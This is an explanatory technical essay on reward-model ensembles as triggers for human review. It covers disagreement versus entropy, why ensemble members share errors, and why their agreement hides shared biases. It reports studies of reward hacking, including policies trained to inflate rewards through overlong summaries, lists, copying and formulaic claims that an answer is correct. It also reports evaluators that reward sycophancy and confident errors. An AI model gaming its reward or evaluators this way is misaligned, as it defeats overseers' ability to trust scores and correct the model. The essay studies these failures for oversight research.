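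When μ = 1, s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and the average margin is 0.5, the verdict of a three-member ensemble is wrong in 2.7% of ordinary cases and 12.8% of shifted ones, so it is useful to know which type a case is. With 50 members, the figures are 1.8% and 2.3%, so knowing the type hardly matters.

The general result is an upper bound on this difference:

q(shifted) − q(ordinary) ≤ 0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²) / (Ms²)

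In the example, the bound is about 22 percentage points with three members and 1.3 points with 50 members. More members make the spread a clearer sign that a case is shifted, but they also average out the noise that made shifted cases risky.

Gleave and Irving found that disagreement followed error more closely in larger ensembles. Their finding is compatible with the bound because they correlated disagreement by itself with the size of the error, whereas the bound limits what disagreement can add once the average margin is known.

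Bernardino and Aparicio then simulated review queues for ensembles of three to 50 members, with noise one to six times as large on shifted cases as on ordinary ones. They ran each of the 40 settings 200 times. The ensembles' verdicts were wrong on 2.3% to 9.7% of cases. With enough reviewers to check 10% of cases, a queue ranked by Jensen–Shannon disagreement contained fewer of the mistakes than a queue ranked by entropy in every setting, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

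Most mistakes in these simulations have an average margin close to zero, and ranking by entropy puts those cases first. Ranking by disagreement also moves up cases where the members' margins vary widely but their average is clearly positive or negative, and the ensemble is usually right about those. When ordinary and shifted cases have the same amount of noise, differences in spread are due to chance, but they still change the order of the review queue.

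Using the spread as well as entropy made little difference. A score calculated from the error formula, with all the parameters known, caught at most 3.7 percentage points more of the mistakes than entropy did. With shifted noise at six times the ordinary level, its advantage fell from 3.4 points with three members to 0.8 with 50. Another combined score might do better, because the formula assumes that the verdict comes from the average margin, but the simulated verdicts came from the average probability.

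### How far the simulation applies

A loss of 13 to 65 points is large, but it comes entirely from simulated cases with Gaussian noise. Bernardino and Aparicio were interested in deepfake detection, but they didn't test a trained detector or a reward model. The loss also depends on the simulation's settings. In a noisier version, where the ensembles were wrong on 11% to 15% of cases, the loss was 12 to 21 points.

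Some of the assumptions probably make disagreement look more informative than it is. One is that the members' own noise is independent, but reward models fine-tuned from the same language model have a lot in common. In the formula, this means more shared ambiguity and less individual noise, both of which make the spread less informative.

A different assumption favors entropy. Every simulated case has a right answer, and the shared ambiguity is equally large on all of them, so a prediction near 50% always means a substantial chance of a mistake that a reviewer could fix. In human preference data, people are simply divided on some cases, and a prediction near 50% on those may not be a mistake.

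### Confident mistakes have low entropy

Entropy also has a weakness, which Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge and medical questions. To measure a model's uncertainty, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy over the groups. They also trained a correctness probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal representation of a question whether its answer will be right.

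They compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the results depended on the model:

| Model | Entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
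| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The Qwen model gave the same answer every time to many questions, so the entropy of those answers was zero. Some were right and others wrong, and no entropy threshold can separate them. The probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. On biomedical questions, entropy alone could not bring the error rate among the Ministral model's accepted answers down to 15% at any useful level of coverage. Combining entropy with the probe made lower error rates possible and improved most other results. The clearest exception was the hardest medical benchmark, where adding the probe to this type of entropy did not reliably help the system meet its target error rates.

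This result from Phillips and colleagues doesn't support using disagreement, because their study had no ensemble and the signal they added came from a classifier trained on labels of right and wrong answers. In a preference ensemble, disagreement can't catch the confident mistakes that entropy misses. Jensen–Shannon disagreement is one part of the entropy of the average prediction and can't exceed it, so both are close to zero when the average is almost certain.

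Additional models can still reveal one model's confident mistake, as long as they don't share it. If one reward model gives a 99% probability that response A is better and three others give 30%, the average is about 47%. The entropy of that average is high, even though the first model's own entropy is close to zero. Ranking by the ensemble's entropy therefore captures this benefit of using several models without a separate disagreement score.

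### A case where disagreement wins

Disagreement did much better than entropy in at least one comparison on real data. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models simulate survey respondents from 12 countries and compared the results with existing answers to 60 questions. The task was to find which estimates of the difference between two countries were off by more than 10 percentage points. Disagreement between the models had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.65 for the entropy of their combined answers.

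For five of the six models, disagreement between models also predicted a model's bad estimates better than the variation between its own repeated answers did, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.58 on the same estimates. When Zerhoudi pooled the repeated-answer variation of all six models, though, it did as well as disagreement.

Using disagreement to select estimates for human review would have helped modestly. Of the estimates that the survey data could clearly confirm or reject, 63.7% were bad. Sending people the 20% of all estimates on which the models disagreed most would have reduced this share to 54.8% among those that remained. Disagreement was also less useful for estimates about a single country (AUROC 0.71), partly because some errors that all six models share cancel out only when two countries are compared.

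The most likely reason entropy did so badly here and so well in the simulations is that the two studies count different things as mistakes. If a country is evenly divided on a question, the right estimate is 50%, and a model that gives it has high entropy but no error. In the simulations, every case has one right answer, so a prediction of 50% is wrong half the time.

An operator who wants the reward model to pick the right response in each comparison has good reason to start with entropy. An operator who wants it to predict what share of people would prefer each response has more reason to look at disagreement, and Gleave and Irving measured something closer to this kind of prediction.

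### When people themselves disagree

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. If every comparison in the dataset were equally contested and annotators chose independently, about 75% of people would prefer one response and 25% the other. A reward model that always picked the majority's favorite would then still contradict about a quarter of the individual labels.

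Ranking by entropy puts the most contested of these comparisons first. Suppose an ensemble scores 1,000 comparisons, 800 of them easy, and reviewers can check 100. People are evenly divided on another 150, and every member correctly predicts 50%. The remaining 50 are unfamiliar, and half of the members predict 90% while half predict 30%, for an average of 60%. People would agree on the right answer to each of these 50, but the ensemble gets 20 of them (40%) wrong.

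| Queue ranked by | Evenly divided cases | Unfamiliar cases | Verdicts reviewers would change | Real mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 50 | 50 | 45 | 20 |

Disagreement finds all 20 of the verdicts that people would agree were mistakes, and entropy finds none of them. Entropy leads by 50 to 45 if the operator counts every changed verdict as a mistake caught, but that count includes changes on evenly divided cases, where the reviewer has only replaced one defensible choice with another.

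The numbers are invented, but the same thing probably happens in real data. When Gleave and Irving tried to explain why choosing the most doubtful comparisons had not helped training, they noted that label noise varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to mask epistemic uncertainty. Label noise also makes many evaluations hard to interpret. A test with one human label per comparison can't distinguish a mistaken verdict from a minority opinion, so it will tend to favor entropy. With several labels per comparison, the operator could count as mistakes only the verdicts that a clear majority rejects.

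Even so, a system that skips every case where annotators are evenly divided would miss some that need human review. Annotators may be split because they couldn't check a fact. If two summaries give different dates for the same event, hurried readers may choose between them on style, while a reviewer with access to the source can quickly check the date. Annotators may also be split because a response is useful to most readers and harmful to a few. The average preference is then a poor measure of how bad the wrong choice would be, and someone has to decide whether the harm is acceptable.

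Other divided cases need a rule. If users are split on whether an assistant should give its own opinion on abortion, having individual reviewers decide each case will produce inconsistent answers. It would make more sense to send a few of these cases to whoever sets the policy and then apply the decision to the rest.

The remaining problem is telling divided taste from a lack of relevant training data. Wang and colleagues partly address it with a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. The distribution tends to have more separate peaks when human annotators disagree more. A cheaper check is to have several people label each case in a sample with high entropy and low disagreement. If the labelers mostly agree, the models fail to capture something that people can see, and the rest of those cases belong in the review queue.

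## Why do models trained on the same data make the same mistakes?

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same labels and start from the same language model. A bias in either can lead all of them to the same mistake, which a disagreement trigger can't catch. How well an ensemble does in an experiment therefore depends on how many shared errors the design allows.

### A favorable test with synthetic labels

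*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported some of the best results for ensembles. Overoptimization is the stage of reward hacking at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls. To avoid paying human judges, the researchers measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its scores to assign preference labels to pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

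The five rewards were combined in one of three ways: the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are conservative because one low score is enough to pull the result down. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither conservative rule led to any overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. The plain average avoided it only when the labels were clean. With flipped labels, the ensembles' final quality was up to about 75% higher than the average for single models.

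Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality a lot.

The variance of the members' rewards also changed in the way a review trigger requires. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the plain average, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. This suggests that, without the penalty, the policy exploited responses that some members overrated and others didn't.

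Human labeling errors are likely to do more harm than random flips because they follow patterns. Random flips make labels noisier but don't favor any type of response, so they don't teach the members to prefer, say, longer or more confident answers. In the summarization project described earlier, labelers short on time apparently rewarded copying, and training on their labels pushed every reward model toward rewarding it too.

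The five members could share errors that came from their common starting model, but the good results suggest that these were limited. However, Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's scores as the truth, and the gold model is itself a fine-tuned language model that probably has biases of its own. The experiment can't detect any errors that the small models share with it.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

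Eisenstein and colleagues, who worked mostly with human labels, reached a less favorable conclusion. Their three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news stories accurately. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons, while those for news learned from labels of whether one text follows from another.

On familiar data, a reward model's accuracy depended little on which of the five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds it had. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit comparisons, 69.2% on conversations and 91.3% on the news task, and the standard deviation across the 25 models was at most 0.8 percentage points.

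The seeds mattered much more when a model had to pick the best of many responses. The largest Reddit models gave a random summary an average reward of 0.67, and gave the summaries they scored highest out of 64 a reward of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when models with different pretraining did the scoring. Scoring with models that shared the same pretraining exposed less than half of that gap. The gap was about as large for smaller models, so scale did not help.

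The researchers then combined the models into ensembles of five. The table shows results for ensembles that average their members' rewards. A larger reward model served as the evaluator, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which this evaluator scored the chosen output above an output from the starting policy. The win rates are for the largest reward models, and the two reinforcement learning columns are for the smallest, which have 220 million parameters.

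| Reward used | Win rate, Reddit summaries (best of 64) | Win rate, conversations (best of 32) | Evaluator's reward, conversations, λ = 0.05 | Evaluator's reward, conversations, λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.75 | 1.22 |

On Reddit summaries, replacing a single reward model with an ensemble of five that had different pretraining seeds cut the share of lost comparisons from 14.7% to 10%. An ensemble of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds cut it only to 12.7%.

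This protection was limited in reinforcement learning. Halving λ, the weight of the KL penalty, eliminated the gains with a single reward model or a fine-tuning ensemble. With a pretraining ensemble, the evaluator's reward still fell by 30%, although pretraining ensembles of larger models showed no such decline.

The evaluator probably makes all of these methods look better than they are, because it was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. When Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM 2, a general language model from Google, compare the outputs instead, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. An automatic evaluator can therefore share the ensemble's errors, just as another member can.

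### Exploits that the members had in common

To find out what kind of reward hacking remained, the researchers trained policies against each of five reward models with different pretraining, and another against their average. They then looked for large changes in the outputs.

In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses contained lists, and training against three of the five individual reward models produced a similar share. On Reddit posts, the policy trained against the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied twice as much from the post. Training against the individual models also made summaries much longer. On news stories, training against the ensemble or any of the five models made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers.

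These exploits probably have different causes. People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and those with more copying. Every reward model could learn these preferences from the labels, and reinforcement learning then exaggerated them.

The news models learned to reward only factual accuracy, and a short summary without numbers contains less that can be wrong. The models may therefore have scored these summaries correctly by the standard they learned, but that standard was at fault because it ignored usefulness. There is no reason to expect models retrained on the same labels to score such a summary differently from one another, however many seeds are used.

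The lists are harder to explain, since the researchers found no preference for them in the labels. The models must have learned the preference indirectly, from a related feature of the training data or from pretraining. The evidence that all five members share this exploit is also the weakest, because policies trained against two of them did not reach the same share of lists.

### Agreement far from the data

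Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles extrapolate. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but tend to underestimate it for responses far from the data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy's outputs toward such responses, where every ensemble member can make the same wrong extrapolation.

To see how this affects the trigger, suppose the training data contain only summaries of 20 to 40 words, and people slightly prefer the longer ones. Three reward models trained on these data add 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 to the reward for each extra word. The policy then starts to write 100-word summaries, which people would find far too long.

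| Measure | 35 words against 30 | 100 words against 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Standard deviation of margins | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Average preference for the longer summary | 56% | 97% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.685 | 0.148 |
| Jensen–Shannon disagreement | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

The models' margins spread out as the summary gets longer, but the average margin grows just as fast. The standard deviation stays at about a sixth of the average, so the reward intervals for the two summaries don't overlap at β = 1. Ranking the queue by entropy moves the 100-word summary toward the bottom. Jensen–Shannon disagreement increases, but only to about 2% of its value for the split verdict in the earlier example.

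The standard deviation of margins is the only measure here that would move the bad summary well up the queue. It would also move up an excellent response that all three models rightly preferred by a wide margin, so it would not reliably find exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on uncertainty estimates that explicitly account for distance from the training data.

Adding models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. According to a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the reward models' errors average out to zero, the gap between the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble and the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Halving the gap would therefore take about four times as many models. If the models share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the one that is best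 according to the biased average, so extra models make the ensemble's scores more stable but not more accurate.

### More disagreement, but not about the exploits

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, so a review trigger with a fixed threshold would probably have sent more cases to people as the risk grew. But the policy also produced more of the outputs that the ensemble members wrongly rewarded, and the members would have disagreed little or not at all about those.

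The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured whether the reward models gave the same ranking to five responses sampled from the current policy for each prompt. If all five summaries are twice as long as they should be, length hardly affects their order, so the models rank them by other features and may well disagree. A reviewer who received two of these summaries might decide which was better without noticing that both were far too long.

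Comparing each output with a response from the original policy would make the margin reflect their difference in length. But if every ensemble member overrates long summaries, all the margins will favor the new output, and the trigger won't flag it for review. The operator would learn more from tracking simple features of the outputs, such as average length, the share of lists and the amount of copying. All three changed enough to be obvious without a reward model, but this method only catches changes in features that someone thinks to track.

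Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure the spread of rewards on the exploits themselves. The conclusion that a trigger would miss them is an inference, based on separate policies that changed in the same way even though each was trained against a different member. The inference is strong for the news summaries, where all the members led to the same result, and weaker for the lists.

### Shared mistakes in newer models

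Reward models have improved a lot since 2023, but some of their common errors remain. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One was the leader on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, and three others were close to the best available. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

In one test, researchers gave five reward models two versions of the same wrong answer, one stated directly and one with an admission of uncertainty. All five significantly preferred the direct version. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of these models would therefore tend to favor confident errors, and its members would often agree.

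In another test, Fein and colleagues gave each reward model questions it could answer correctly without help, but added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The five models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. We can't tell from these rates how often all five would be wrong together, because the researchers tested the models one at a time. If all five had faced the same questions, they would have made the same mistake on about 1% of them if their errors were independent, and on 24% if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

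Disagreement is more likely to reveal length bias, because the direction of the bias varied between models. The older model favored long answers, while several of the newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues note that the developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for length, and that such efforts can overcorrect. An ensemble with both types of model would disagree about many long answers, but if all its models had overcorrected, they would agree on the wrong judgment for some of them.

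Studies have directly measured overlapping errors in general language models, which developers use to build reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers.

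On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about 8. But agreement was still around 40% for models that shared neither. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Different model names are therefore weak evidence that the models' errors are independent.

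More accurate models also had more similar errors. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two accurate models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question will appear to share an error. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

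Observed agreement is the average probability that two models would choose the same answer, and chance agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would produce. Without correcting for chance agreement, two models that are each right 90% of the time would seem similar just because they are usually right. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

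Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

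In a more recent test, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In about half of the wrong answers on those items, the judge reported a contradiction between two texts that the human labels did not record.

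### Do more varied members help?

If shared training causes shared errors, developers could try to reduce them by varying the ensemble members' pretraining, preference data or model family. The evidence for each approach is uneven.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most direct test of ensembles whose members were pretrained differently. These ensembles did better than ones whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, but their members still shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text, so they were far less varied than they could have been.

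*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about success and ability higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and friendship higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both base models, using the same preference data and settings.

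Five reward models built on Gemma would therefore probably share its preference, and a mixed ensemble could expose it. But many of these differences are matters of taste, so some of the extra disagreement would trigger reviews of cases with no mistake to correct. Christian and colleagues did not test whether a mixed ensemble resists an exploit.

The evidence on different preference data is less direct. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate parts of one dataset, used one to train a policy and kept the other to check it. Both models' scores rose at first, then diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. This gap revealed some overoptimization. But splitting one dataset doesn't remove a bias present throughout it, such as a preference that most labelers share.

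Using training data from different sources might make reward models' mistakes differ more than changing the base model does. Fein and colleagues tested how often reward models sided with a user who made a wrong suggestion. Two models built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but trained by different developers, did so 31% and 58% of the time. A Qwen-based model of the same size, trained with the same pipeline as the 31% model, did so 24% of the time. Changing the training pipeline therefore made a larger difference for this bias than changing the base model. This is only one comparison, each model had its own set of questions, and the pipelines may have differed in more than their data. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't treat a new base model as a substitute for new labels.

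In the most direct test of mixing model families, doing so barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to determine whether the model treated each claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within a family and 8.9% between families. With another type of probe, the shares were 8.4% within a family and 8.9% between families.

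The reason is that accuracy matters as well as correlation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If they come from the same family and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. If they come from different families and the correlation is 0.26, 8.2% do. But if the model from the other family is less accurate and accepts 28% of false claims, 10.3% get past both, so the mixed pair misses more than the same-family pair.

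Across all pairs of models, the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing ensemble members could therefore gain much more by measuring shared errors on labeled cases than by simply picking models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested general language models on claims with clear answers, so the figures for reward models could differ.

A mixed ensemble can still be better than a single model. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), five judges from three model families scored 32 attempted solutions to each of a set of school math problems. Compared with using single judges, averaging all five scores raised the share of problems where the top-scored solution was correct by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the judges overrated that solution. But in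 a separate test by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Neither test shows whether using several families caused the benefit.

Longer optimization can eliminate that benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on school math problems. The reward came from other language models, which estimated the probability that each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to fill its solutions with formulaic reasoning and unsupported claims that the answer was right.

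The researchers then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This average is fairly conservative because a single very low probability reduces the reward a lot. An evaluator that gives a solution a 1% chance of being correct contributes −4.6, while one that gives it a 100% chance contributes 0. Accuracy collapsed anyway, because the policy learned patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators rated as correct.

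These evaluators were general language models answering a question, not reward models trained on preferences, and one of them was the model being trained. The experiment is still a hard test of the idea that different model families will catch each other's mistakes, because long training gave the policy many chances to find errors the evaluators shared.

A small number of known answers worked much better than the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in 10% of its prompts, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. With the correct answer in only 1% of prompts, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

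## What can agreement hide, and how would a random audit find it?

An ensemble's agreement can hide any error its members share, including the preference for overlong summaries described above. A better disagreement score would not help, because the shared error cancels out of the calculation. Afrin and Shihab show this by splitting each model's error into a shared part and an individual part.

### Why disagreement contains no shared error

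Let q be the true quality of a response. Model j gives the response a score of

r_j = q + c + u_j

where c is the error that every model makes on this response and u_j is model j's own error. Both kinds of error average zero over the possible responses to a prompt, and they are independent of each other and between models. The scores must be on a common scale, with no differences in baseline. The same algebra works for margins, with q as the true margin.

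When J models score the response, the error of their average score is c plus the average of the individual errors. Averaging leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual errors by J:

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement depends on how far each model's score is from the average score r̄. With ū as the average of the individual errors, this distance is

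r_j − r̄ = (q + c + u_j) − (q + c + ū) = u_j − ū

The true quality cancels, and so does the shared error. If disagreement is the average of these squared distances, its expected value is

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

However large c is, it adds nothing to the disagreement.

If five models' errors each have a variance of 1, the correlation ρ between two models' errors is the part of that variance they share. The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would be as accurate as the average of the actual models. For J models, it is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

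| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The two middle columns always add up to 1, so the ensemble that disagrees most has the most reliable average. A developer who chose among these four ensembles for their agreement would pick the least reliable one. Adding models doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.6, even an infinitely large ensemble is equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent models.

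A trigger is used differently, to compare cases scored by the same ensemble. But if the errors follow a bell curve and have the same variances on every case, the disagreement on a case is statistically independent of the error in the ensemble's average score. Ranking cases by disagreement would then find mistakes no better than choosing cases at random.

Disagreement becomes useful, though sometimes only slightly, when the individual errors are larger on some cases than on others. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 on ordinary cases, and Var(u) is four times as large on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement then rises from 0.32 on ordinary cases to 1.28 on unfamiliar ones, but the variance of the average's error rises only from 0.68 to 0.92, so the typical error is about 16% larger. Separating the two groups would therefore gain little, as Bernardino and Aparicio's bound also implies.

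### Why no calculation on the scores can find it

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic, however sophisticated, can recover the shared error from the scores without further assumptions.

1. Pick any feature of the responses, such as length, and let h be a number that depends on it and averages zero over the possible responses.
2. Imagine a second world in which the true quality of each response is q + h and the shared error is c − h. The individual errors are the same as before.
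3. In that world, model j's score is (q + h) + (c − h) + u_j, which equals q + c + u_j. Every model therefore gives every response exactly the same score as in the first world.
4. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result in both worlds, so it can't determine which of the two shared errors is the real one.

Suppose three models give a long summary scores of 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9. These scores fit two explanations equally well. The summary's true quality may be 3.0, or it may be 0.5 and all three models overrate summaries of this length by about 2.5.

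A method can go further by assuming something about how the errors arise, but its answer then depends on that assumption being right. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, gives an accounting example. Four open language models read passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies and flagged the reports that state a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four gave the same answer on about 89% of the reports. Gun fitted a standard statistical model that estimates each annotator's accuracy without knowing the right answers, by assuming that the annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. The statistical model estimated the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong at below 0.01%. Two other language models then read a sample of the reports in full, and their readings imply that about 5% of the unanimous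 "no" answers were wrong.

Gun also changed a rule that applied to all four models, so that limits stated in attached loan agreements counted as well as those in the report itself. Each model had flagged 20% to 22% of reports before the change, and that share rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so an operator who monitored only disagreement would hardly have noticed the increase in flagged reports.

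The full readings revealed 16 wrong unanimous "no" answers in the main sample, and Gun traced all of them to rules that the four models shared. Some limits were in passages that the models never received, and others were of a kind that the prompt didn't cover. Reward models can share such rules too. If the software cuts off the end of every long response before scoring it, every member of the ensemble will miss an error in the last paragraph, whatever its training data or model family.

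### Choosing the best response enlarges the hidden error

So far the errors average zero, but choosing the highest-scoring response favors positive errors, as explained earlier. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this effect. Let K be the number of candidate responses, and let v be the variance of the average score's error. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, then

expected overstatement of the chosen response ≤ √(2v ln K)

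To derive this, let z_k be the average score's error on candidate k. For any positive number t, e raised to the power t × (the largest z_k) can't exceed the sum of e^(t × z_k) over all the candidates, because the largest error is one of the terms in that sum. The assumption about large errors limits the expected value of each term to e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

expected largest error ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2

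The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v ln K). The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to it.

For the five-model ensembles in the earlier example, the limits are as follows.

| Candidates K | Correlation 0 (v = 0.20) | Correlation 0.6 (v = 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.37 |
| 64 | 1.29 | 2.38 |
| 4,096 | 1.82 | 3.36 |

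Squaring the number of candidates raises the limit by only 41%. Correlation between errors matters more. Increasing it from 0 to 0.6 raises the limit by 84% for any number of candidates.

Disagreement does not reveal this. If the errors follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.6, the shared part makes up 88% of the chosen response's expected error (0.60 out of 0.68). The expected disagreement on that response stays at 0.32, whether it is the best of 4 candidates or of 4,096. In the experiments described earlier, disagreement did rise during reinforcement learning. Under this model, it rose because the policy had moved toward responses with larger individual errors, so the rise does not measure the shared error.

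The formula is better for comparing ensembles than for predicting losses. In Afrin and Shihab's 120 simulated settings, the overstatement of the chosen response never exceeded 56% of its limit. Their limit on the loss of true quality compared with the best candidate is twice as large, and the simulated loss never exceeded 12% of it. The formulas also cover a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has learned. Policy training that leads to reward hacking breaks this condition.

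*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves the counterpart for policy training in the theorem described earlier, which shows that a growing ensemble keeps any bias its members share. The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, and the paper has no ensemble experiments. The theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as the KL penalty shrinks. With rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant in front of the 1/√n rate is about 7 when the penalty's weight is 1, but about 5 billion when the weight is 0.1.

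### How much error do real models share?

Afrin and Shihab tested their theory on reward models from three families, using responses from two small language models with 360 million and 500 million parameters. They used a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. Their four-model ensembles, each equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, overstated the quality of the response they ranked highest out of 32 by 33% and 46% less than a single model did. But the gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. Averaging therefore reduced inflated scores more than it improved the choice of response.

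The figure of 1.5 could be too low, because the separate reward model used as a reference makes mistakes too. Subtracting its score from every member's score adds the same random error to all of them, which looks exactly like an error the members share. In a simulation where the true variance of the average's error was 0.625, a noisy reference raised the estimate to 1.626 without changing the disagreement. Two references with independent errors would fix this, but they are hard to find. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

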